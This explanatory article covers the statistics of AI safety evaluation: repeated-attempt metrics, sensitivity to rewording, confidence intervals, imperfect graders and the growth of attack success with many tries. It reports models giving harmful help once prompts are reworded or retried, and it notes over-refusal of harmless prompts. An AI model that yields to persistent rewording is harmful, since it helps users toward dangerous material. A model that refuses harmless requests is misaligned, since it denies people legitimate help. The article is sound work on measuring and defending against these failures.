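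An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If every task had had a 61% success rate, the figure for eight attempts would have been about 2%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that variation in success rates among tasks can only raise pass^k above the value calculated from the average. The difference can be large. For the two invented models, pass^k over 100 attempts would be about 37% for Model A and 99% for Model B.

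*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applies the score to the safety of recent models working as office agents. Its 110 tasks are harmless requests with a hidden risk, such as scheduling a meeting about a resignation without revealing it on a shared calendar. Each model attempted each task five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. Counting tasks with at least one safe attempt instead reverses the order of the last two, with DeepSeek at 51.8% and Gemini at 46.4%.

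Li and colleagues built the benchmark from difficult cases, tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two of three runs, so these percentages don't describe ordinary office work. They also counted stopping to ask the user as safe, so an agent that always stopped would get a perfect score. Pass^k also magnifies grading errors, because a task fails if even one safe attempt is wrongly marked unsafe. If a grader wrongly flagged 2% of safe attempts, an agent that always acted safely would pass all five attempts on only about 90% of the tasks. Li and colleagues' grader matched the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of the attempts they checked.

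### Changing the wording

Users who want the same thing rarely type the same words. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested 25 rewordings of each of 65 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. Both models refused more than 94% of the rewordings. But for 27.7% of the original prompts, GPT-4o gave partial or full help on at least one rewording, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%.

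The failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If each of GPT-4o's rewordings had been equally likely to fail, at 4.4%, about 67% of the starting prompts would have failed at least once, more than twice the actual share. Heverin also scored each prompt by the entropy of its labels, which is zero when all 25 answers have the same label and highest when the three labels are equally common. The median was zero for both models. The kind of material requested mattered more than the style of rewording. GPT-4.1 gave at least partial help with 24% of the rewordings that asked for ransomware text and with none of those that asked for malware code.

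Heverin put each rewording to the model only once, so we can't tell whether the new wording caused a failure or the original would also have failed on a later try. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and four others, at temperature zero. To address the problem of single tries, they also repeated the original wording five times for two of the models. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in their text, but no safety label changed between repeats for either model. The label changes between wordings were therefore very probably due to the wordings, at least for those two models.

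Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in their original wording but a failure in at least one other wording. The most dangerous rewording varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 14.9% of the original requests and on no more than that under any one rewording, but it failed on 27.8% under at least one of the five wordings. This share grows with the number of wordings, as a flip rate does with the number of repeats. On average, testing one wording found about 53% of the failures found by testing all five, and testing three found 85%. Most of the rewordings came from the same translation software, so a more varied set might have exposed more failures.

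Zhou and colleagues also sorted the requests by whether a model refused all five wordings, only some of them, or none. The two GPT models refused only some wordings for 15% to 18% of requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 38.6%. Over-refusal also depended on wording. In a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, models answered the original wording but refused another for 6% to 18% of the prompts.

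A benchmark's average score can stay stable under rewording even when the results for individual requests change, because the changes partly cancel out. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh an operational goal against harm, reports that paraphrasing the goals moved four models' scores by at most about 5 points, and takes this as evidence that wording had little effect. But in Zhou and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's average failure rate stayed between 4.3% and 7.0% across wordings, while 12.4% of the requests failed under at least one wording.

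## How many answers a test needs

A model that gave harmful help in 3 of 100 answers has a measured failure rate of 3%, but another hundred answers might contain one failure or seven. Testers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of tests.

The interval that most textbooks teach first is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n), where r is the measured rate and n is the number of answers. For 3 failures in 100 it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. For no failures in 100 it runs from 0% to 0%, as if 100 safe answers proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. One alternative is the Wilson interval:

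(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The extra terms keep the interval between 0% and 100%, and they matter less as n grows. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) reports that several groups of statisticians recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. Another method, Clopper–Pearson, usually gives a wider interval than necessary.

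| Failures | Answers | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 2.7% to 3.4% |

The interval covers only the chance variation from sampling a model's answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model. Collecting more answers from one version of a model would not reveal that kind of variation.

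### A test with no failures

A model with failure rate p gives n safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent answers without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 3% after 100 safe answers and about 0.1% after 3,000.

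*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the exact figure for a failure rate of 1% as 299 prompts. It also calculates how much a clean result should shift a tester's beliefs. If the tester is deciding whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, 138 safe answers in a row double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. Distinguishing between two low failure rates takes many more prompts than ruling out a high one.

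The same arithmetic applies to a single prompt. A model that fails a prompt 5% of the time will usually pass three repeats, and a tester needs 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The rule of three depends on what n counts. Three hundred safe answers to one prompt limit the failure rate for that prompt only. Suppose a tester asks 100 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If the model is like Model A, which fails equally often on every prompt, the 1,000 answers limit its average failure rate to about 0.3%. If it is like Model B, which always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest, the repeats add no information and the limit is about 3%. The tester doesn't know which kind of model this is, so the only limit that holds in every case is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

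Published rates of zero often come without the information needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked for the earliest suitable document from each of several developers that reported a rate of zero or close to it. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and the number of attempts in Google's Gemini report varied from 5 to 30. If a report gives 0% without the number of answers, the measured rate could even have been a small positive number rounded down.

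### New prompts or more repeats

Suppose a tester can collect 2,000 answers. The tester could ask 2,000 prompts once each, or 200 prompts ten times each. Both designs give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but the first estimate is much more precise.

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. With K prompts and n repeats of each, the square of the standard error is:

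(variance between prompts) ÷ K + (mean of p(1 − p)) ÷ (K × n)

Here p is the per-prompt failure rate. The first part comes from which prompts happened to be in the test, and the second comes from chance in the model's answers. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same result. Adding prompts shrinks both parts, but, as that paper points out, adding repeats shrinks only the second.

If a model fails half the time on 10% of prompts and never on the others, its average failure rate is 5%. Where p is the failure rate on a given prompt, the variance of p between prompts is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05², or 0.0225, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025.

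| Test | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 repeat | 200 | 1.54 points |
| 200 prompts, 10 repeats | 2,000 | 1.12 points |
| 200 prompts, unlimited repeats | unlimited | 1.06 points |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 repeat | 2,000 | 0.49 points |

Asking the 200 prompts nine more times cuts the standard error by about a quarter. Asking 1,800 new prompts once each, which produces the same number of answers, cuts it by about two-thirds. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the tester would report about 5% ± 2.2 points in the first case and 5% ± 1 point in the second.

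Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts on programming problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two sets of instructions. On average, a model's five attempts at a problem all succeeded or all failed about 80% of the time, so repeats had little variation to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In the worked case, the limit is 31%. The study tested coding rather than safety, at a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would help more at higher temperatures or with more borderline prompts.

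A common mistake is to treat all the answers as if they came from different prompts. In the worked case, this would give the 200 prompts with ten repeats a standard error of 0.49 points instead of the correct 1.12. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that this mistake made their intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of models were too close to separate.

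But the right interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a tester cares only about the 200 prompts in the worked case, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and the standard error with ten repeats is 0.35 points. For a claim about other requests of the same kind, the standard error is 1.12 points. Readers of a safety score usually want to know about untested requests, so the larger figure is normally the one to report. Even that figure assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of those requests.

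In January 2026, NIST released a draft of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In it, NIST asks testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released software for the same problem, called *HiBayES*. It fits hierarchical statistical models, which estimate each prompt's rate and the spread of rates across prompts together. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, used HiBayES to compare four methods. The methods that ignored how answers were grouped gave biased estimates, which could make two language models look different when they weren't. NIST also favours this family of statistical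 models for their precision, but notes that they need more assumptions than a plain average.

### When repeats are worth paying for

The comparison between 2,000 prompts and 200 assumes that a new prompt costs nothing to write. In practice, an expert may have to draft it, check it and decide what a safe answer would look like. Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the number of repeats that buys the most precision for a fixed budget:

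√((mean of p(1 − p) ÷ variance between prompts) × (cost of a prompt ÷ cost of an answer))

If a prompt costs as much as 100 answers, the worked case needs about ten repeats per prompt. Asking 200 prompts ten times each would give a standard error of 1.1 points. The same money would pay for only 218 prompts asked once, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

Repeats also help more when a tester compares two models on the same prompts. The same prompts tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out when the tester takes the difference. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collected eight answers to each of 200 prompts from each of several models and compared the models prompt by prompt.

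Suppose a second model fails on the same 10% of prompts as the first, but 40% of the time instead of 50%. Their true average failure rates then differ by one percentage point. With ten repeats per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points if each model had a separate set of 200 prompts, and about 0.5 if both had the same 200. With a single repeat of the shared prompts, it would be 1.6. Using ten repeats instead of one therefore cuts the error by about two-thirds, compared with a quarter when measuring one model alone.

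The main use of repeats, though, is to find unstable prompts. In the worked case, 20 of the 200 prompts are unstable. Asking each prompt once produces about ten failures, and the tester can't tell whether those prompts fail always or only sometimes. The other ten unstable prompts look safe. Asking each prompt ten times exposes nearly all 20 and shows that each fails about half the time. A developer can then decide whether to reduce the effect of random sampling, as with Model A, or to look for what the failing prompts have in common, as with Model B.

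In a real example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments were logically valid, but the results varied in different ways. The models' results on the same question were more consistent for the tables than for the arguments, but their results differed more from one table question to the next.

Finding such patterns can take only a few repeats. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that two or three attempts per problem were enough to estimate how much of the variance came from each source. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fitted a statistical model of how success rates vary across tasks. With five attempts per task, its results closely matched those from 80 attempts.

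A tester can therefore ask every prompt two or three times and save most of the repeats for prompts where the model failed. The failure that led the tester to select a prompt should not count towards that prompt's failure rate. If Model A fails once on a prompt and the tester then collects 20 more answers, the failure rate among those 20 will be about 1% on average. Including the first answer would raise the average to nearly 6%.

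### Broadwater's case for many repeats

Broadwater argues for repeating prompts many more times. The method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, is named after engineering tests that run equipment under extra heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. It stresses models by repeating prompts and raising the temperature setting. The study tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N) on prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark built from risk categories in regulations and company policies.

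A shallow test collected three answers per prompt at temperature zero. A deep test collected 100 per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Broadwater reports about 225 prompts in one paper on the study and about 90 in the other. The lower figure, five prompts from each of 18 categories, fits the 9,000 answers per model at temperature zero.

In the paper with 225 prompts, failure rates rise with the number of answers and then level off. The paper concludes that shallow testing "systematically underestimates" how often models fail.

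The average failure rate, by contrast, is no more likely to be too low overall with three answers per prompt than with 100, although it is noisier. Consider a prompt that fails 5% of the time. A test with three answers will record a rate of 0% about 86% of the time, 33% about 13.5% of the time, and 67% or more about 0.7% of the time. Most such tests record too low a rate, but a few record one that is far too high, and the average of all of them is exactly 5%. Over a large set of prompts, the errors cancel.

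The share of prompts that fail at least once grows with the number of answers per prompt, as it did for all four of Broadwater's models. In the worked case with an average failure rate of 5%, about 5% of prompts would fail at least once with one answer each, 8.75% with three and 10% with ten. In the paper with about 90 prompts, Broadwater describes the curve of failure rates more carefully, saying that the average is already above zero with one answer per prompt, then shifts and settles as more answers are added.

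GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma scored nearly the same in the study's shallow test, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deep test, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. These failure rates can't be compared directly with the shallow-test scores, because an answer that neither refuses nor gives harmful help gets half marks in the score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate. Applying the shallow test's scoring rule to the deep test's labels gives 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.876 for Gemma.

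Both models still did worse in the deep test, by more than chance can plausibly explain. With three answers to each of 90 prompts, chance variation in the answers would typically move a score by less than 0.02, but Gemma's fell by 0.10. The number of answers can't have caused the drops either, because the score is an average. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the prompts or the grading.

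Even with three answers, the models failed at substantial rates. Broadwater reports an average failure rate of 14.4% across the four models in the shallow test, and 31.9% for the worst. Both deep-test rates above are well below 31.9%.

The results also show that repeating the same prompts many times can add little precision. Gemma's 9,000 answers came from only 90 prompts. Treating the answers as independent would give its 19.5% failure rate a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. But if Gemma nearly always gave the same kind of answer to the same prompt at temperature zero, the standard error for similar prompts in general would be close to 4.2 points.

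The better argument for collecting many answers per prompt is that repeating prompts a tester already has can cost very little. Broadwater estimates that testing one of these models on 225 prompts would cost about $0.06 with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50. Broadwater also found that the test's estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Larger models cost much more to run, and careful human grading would cost more still.

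### What an imperfect grader does to a low rate

All of these calculations assume that the grader labels every answer correctly. Two numbers describe how far a grader falls short. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the rate that the grader reports will on average be:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

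This table applies the formula to a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, labelling 10,000 answers.

| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | Safe answers flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 5.0% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 80 | 16.8% |

When the true failure rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is about eleven times too high, and more than nine in ten of the answers the grader flags are safe. When the true rate is 20%, the measured rate is too low because the grader misses more failures than it raises false alarms. If a developer reduced a model's true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only from 1.8% to 1.1%.

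False alarms also build up over repeats. If a model never failed and the grader wrongly flagged 1% of its answers, independently each time, 3% of prompts would have at least one flagged answer after three repeats, and 63% would after 100. False alarms may explain why some prompts lost their clean record in Broadwater's deep test. Broadwater checked 100 of the grader's labels by hand but doesn't give an error rate. The paper recommends further checking how the grader separates safe answers from unclear refusals. Unclear refusals made up 14% of Gemma's answers, so most of its failure rate depends on where the grader drew that line.

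### How often graders are wrong

Published checks of graders give very different results, partly because they use different kinds of answers. In the rewording study, Zhou and colleagues had one person label 185 answers without seeing the grader's labels. The person and the grader agreed closely on unsafe compliance (Cohen's kappa of 0.86), although the check relied on a single person.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that accept audio, compared a grader with human labels on 500 answers. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused and then added harmless related material, such as an explanation of the danger. If a model with a true failure rate of 1% gave a similar mix of safe answers, this grader would flag about 14.5% of its answers as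 unsafe.

Automatic graders are less accurate on answers that are harder to judge. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labeled 240 answers, which were chosen to include many that automatic graders disagreed on. Even after discussion, the two could call only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful. On those, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama-Guard, a model built for this kind of grading, 102 times.

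*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest of these audits, used 6,642 human labels and found that safety graders did little better than chance. The answers came mostly from attacks on four open models, and another grader had already flagged all of them as harmful. Human labellers judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. This selection removed nearly all the easy refusals, so the result doesn't mean that graders are right only half the time in ordinary tests. A grader that did no better than chance on the hardest 5% of answers but labelled the rest correctly would be 97.5% accurate overall.

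The audit still gives strong reason for caution about tests that draw a large number of answers and count an attack as successful if any answer is flagged, because each extra answer is another chance for a false alarm. Using several graders does not reliably fix this, because on some kinds of request almost all the graders made the same mistake.

Graders' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence. A difference in measured failure rates between two subjects may therefore come partly from the grader.

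### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, an observed rate of 1.79% becomes 1% after correction.

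The tester has to estimate both numbers from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In simulated tests with 1,000 answers and 200 human-checked ones, using a fairly weak grader, intervals without the correction almost always missed the true value, while the corrected ones captured it about 95% of the time.

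The correction works much less well for rare failures. Its standard error is approximately:

√(o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Here o is the observed rate among n answers, s is sensitivity, c is specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe answers and failures that people have labelled to estimate the grader's errors. With the table's true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 answers in the test, 500 labelled safe answers and 100 labelled failures, the standard error is about 0.58 percentage points, nearly six times the rate itself. Almost all of this error comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so grading a million answers would hardly reduce it. To bring it down to 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 16,000 safe answers.

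The formula can also give a negative rate when the grader happens to raise fewer false alarms than expected. A weak grader makes the denominator small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the formula would multiply any error in the observed rate by five.

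Lee and colleagues also compared the correction with measuring the rate from the human labels alone. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough for the correction to give a more precise result. On an easier benchmark, a small grader was accurate enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a failure rate is below a threshold. They adjust the threshold for the grader's errors, so that a limit of 1% would become 1.79% for the grader in the table, and then lower it to allow for uncertainty about those errors. They also find that their method beats human labels alone only when the grader is good enough.

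The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as on the labelled answers. Lee and colleagues show that the share of failures can differ between the two sets without causing bias. But a grader's error rates vary across subjects and kinds of answer, so a tester can't safely apply rates from one benchmark to another. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* offers a statistical framework that assesses the grader in the same analysis that answers the main question.

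When failures are rare, it often takes less work to have people read every flagged answer, as Kadadekar's reviewer did in the batching study. In the top row of the table, a reader would check about 108 of the 10,000 answers, discard the 100 false alarms and confirm the eight real failures. Dividing eight by the sensitivity of 80% gives ten, the true number of failures.

Reading only the answers that a grader flags won't reveal the failures it missed, and if it flags nothing, there are no answers to check. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic grader for agents that carry out customers' transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the kinds of error present and reported a rate of 0% for one batch of conversations. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% doesn't show how high the true rate could be unless people have also labelled some of the answers. If those labels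 showed that the grader catches 20% of failures, 300 answers without a flag would rule out failure rates above about 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader.

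## What changes when a request can be tried many times

A failure rate of 3% is the chance that a model fails on a single try. For a persistent user, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure in k tries. Papers on attacks call this the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k.

If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, a prompt with failure rate p gives k safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

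failure within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model fails 3% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one failure is 26% in ten tries, 50% in 23 and 95% in 100. When the number of tries multiplied by the failure rate is well below one, the chance is close to that product, so ten tries at a failure rate of 0.1% give about a 1% chance.

For a set of prompts, failure within k attempts is the average of this chance over all of them, and it depends on how the failures are spread. After 100 tries, Model A, whose failures are spread evenly, will have failed at least once on about 63% of prompts, while Model B, which always fails on the same few, will have failed on only 1%. These are the highest and lowest results possible for their average failure rate. In general, if the average failure rate is m and tries are independent, failure within k attempts must lie between m and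 1 − (1 − m)^k. It reaches the top of that range only when every prompt has the same failure rate, because otherwise more of the failures land on prompts that have already failed and don't raise the count.

### Why the curve flattens

When researchers repeated attacks on language models thousands of times per prompt, the share of prompts on which at least one attack had succeeded kept rising along a regular curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, ICML 2025) pointed out that the curve seemed to have the wrong shape.

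The puzzle is easiest to see by counting survivors, the prompts that have not failed yet. A single prompt with failure rate p survives k tries with probability (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. This is an exponential fall. A prompt with a rate of 1% has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries, a 13% chance of surviving 200, and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against existing data on 159 harmful prompts and seven models, and each prompt behaved as the formula predicts. But for most of the models, the share of survivors in the whole set fell much more slowly, as a power law:

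share of survivors ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. An exponential fall removes the same fraction of survivors with every 100 extra tries, whereas a power law removes the same fraction each time the number of tries grows tenfold. The paper actually plots the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the share of survivors once most prompts have failed. The same contrast appeared when small models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, so it isn't specific to safety.

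This happens because prompts differ enormously in their failure rates. Suppose half the prompts in a set fail 10% of the time, a quarter fail 1%, an eighth fail 0.1%, and so on. This table gives the share of prompts with no failures after repeated tries.

| Tries | Prompts with a 10% rate | Prompts with a 1% rate | Prompts with a 0.1% rate | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
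| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | nearly 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | 0.005% | 8% |

In each of the three groups, the number of prompts that have never failed falls exponentially as tries increase. Nearly all of the 10% group have failed at least once by 100 tries, and nearly all of the 1% group by 1,000, so the remaining prompts are increasingly ones that rarely fail. Each group is half the size of the one before, so every tenfold increase in tries halves the number remaining. The average failure rate across the set is 5.3%. If every prompt had that rate, fewer than 0.5% would get through 100 tries without failing, instead of 33%.

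Real failure rates vary smoothly and don't come in groups, but the same reasoning works. After k tries, most of the survivors are prompts with failure rates below roughly 1/k, so the curve depends on how many such prompts there are. If the density of failure rates close to zero is C × p^(b − 1), where C is a constant, adding up the survivors gives:

∫ e^(−pk) × C × p^(b − 1) dp ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

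Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The result is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law can appear only if the failure rates close to zero follow this pattern. In the invented set, b is about 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

Meta's Llama 3 8B was the only one of the seven models that did not follow a power law. The attack succeeded on every prompt within the number of tries allowed, so there were no prompts with tiny failure rates to slow the curve, and the share of prompts on which the attack had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. By contrast, if some prompts have a failure rate of exactly zero, the curve levels off below 100%, as it does for Model B.

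The results of a test with one try per prompt and a test with thousands depend on largely different prompts. In the invented set, the prompts with a 10% failure rate account for 95% of the average failure rate, but almost none of them fail for the first time after 100 tries.

### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Measuring failure within 1,000 attempts directly would take 159,000 answers for a set of 159 prompts. With fewer answers, a tester can estimate the chance of at least one failure in k attempts by subtracting the estimate of pass^k from 100%, provided k is no larger than the number of answers per prompt. For example, 3 failures in 100 answers to a prompt give an estimated 27% chance of failure within ten attempts.

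Putting a prompt's measured failure rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k can underestimate its chance of failing at least once in k tries, when k is larger than the number of answers measured. If a prompt has no failures in 100 answers, its measured rate is zero, and the formula gives it no chance of ever failing. But a prompt with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of passing 100 tries without a failure, and would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000.

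Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better method, which they call SABER. It assumes that the per-prompt failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The density at rate p is proportional to:

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The average failure rate is α ÷ (α + β). When p is close to zero, the density's second factor is almost exactly one, so the density is roughly proportional to p^(α − 1). This produces a power law with exponent α.

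The tester tries each prompt n times and counts the failures. For any choice of α and β, the probability that a prompt fails c times is given by the beta-binomial formula:

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) ÷ B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which here makes the probabilities add up to one. A computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most likely across all the prompts. A prompt with no failures in 100 tries therefore counts as evidence of a low rate, but not of a zero rate. With α and β in hand, the prediction for a large number of attempts N is:

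failure within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average failure rate is 0.4 ÷ 4.4, or 9%, and the term in square brackets is about 1.69. After 100 tries, N^(−α) is 0.158, so 27% of prompts have not yet failed. After 1,000 tries, 11% have not. If every prompt had a failure rate of 9%, fewer than 0.1% would remain without a failure after 100 tries. It would take 32 tries for 95% of prompts to fail at least once, compared with about 6,600 under the Beta distribution.

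The short formula is inaccurate for small numbers of attempts. At ten attempts, it gives 33% for this example, when the exact answer is 41%. Replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 corrects nearly all of the error.

A larger α means that survivors disappear faster. With α at 0.4, halving them takes 5.7 times as many tries, and with α at 0.2 it takes 32 times as many. (One passage in the paper describes a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk, which is the reverse of what its formula gives.)

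Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful prompts with three attack methods, two models and two graders, which makes 12 combinations. They used 100 tries per prompt to predict failure within 1,000 and then compared the predictions with the results of 1,000 actual tries. The version they recommend starts from the measured share of failures within n attempts and uses α only to extend it:

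failure within N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share failed within n) × (n ÷ N)^α

If 60% of prompts had failed within 100 tries and α were 0.4, this method would predict that 84% would fail within 1,000. Across the 12 combinations, its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious method, which uses each prompt's measured failure rate, was off by 12.04 points.

Six of the 12 combinations were easy to predict because more than 97% of prompts had failed by 1,000 tries. On the other six, the average errors were 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 points for the simpler method, so SABER's advantage was at least as clear when prediction was harder. However, its predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by as much as 6 points. A developer who used it to set a safety margin should expect the true failure rate to be somewhat higher than predicted.

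The method can also estimate how many tries it takes to reach a chosen share of prompts. Using data from 200 tries per prompt, it predicted that three of the combinations would reach 95% after about 197, 382 and 466 tries. The actual numbers were 223, 320 and 484.

### When more tries reverse a ranking

Suppose system A fails half the time on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, while system B fails 5% of the time on every prompt. On a single try, A's average failure rate is 10%, twice B's. By the fifth try, B has failed on more prompts than A. By the fifteenth, B has failed on 54% of prompts and A on about 20%, because nearly all of A's vulnerable prompts have already failed. B is therefore safer for people who ask once, but less safe against someone who keeps trying.

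Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini reversed with repeated tries. The method with the lower success rate on a single try had overtaken the other by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 92.6% of prompts, compared with 75.2% for the other.

Many published rankings are nevertheless based on a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, uses the chance of failure in one attempt as its headline figure for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. On the chemical test, that figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, those averages would be consistent with a chance of failure within 15 attempts anywhere from 1.4% to 19% for Astra and from 5.7% to 59% for Gemini. Astra may well still do better over 15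 attempts, but the ranges overlap, and only results from repeated attempts could show whether it does.

### Where the predictions can go wrong

All of these formulas assume independent tries. Fresh conversations with an unchanged model nearly meet this assumption if the user repeats exactly the same prompt, but people who want a harmful answer usually change the wording, and their chance of getting one depends on how they change it. Suppose a model fails 6% of the time on half of all possible wordings of a request and never fails on the other half. Someone who picks a new wording at random each time has a 3% chance of getting a harmful answer per try and a 95% chance within 100 tries. Someone who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 50% chance, because half the wordings never work.

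Large collections of attacks can have the same defect. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a bigger collection may conceal one attack repeated many times. A test that counts a thousand near-copies as a thousand tries will make a system look more resistant than it is. The formula also underestimates the chance of failure when a user learns from each refusal, because the failure rate then rises from one try to the next.

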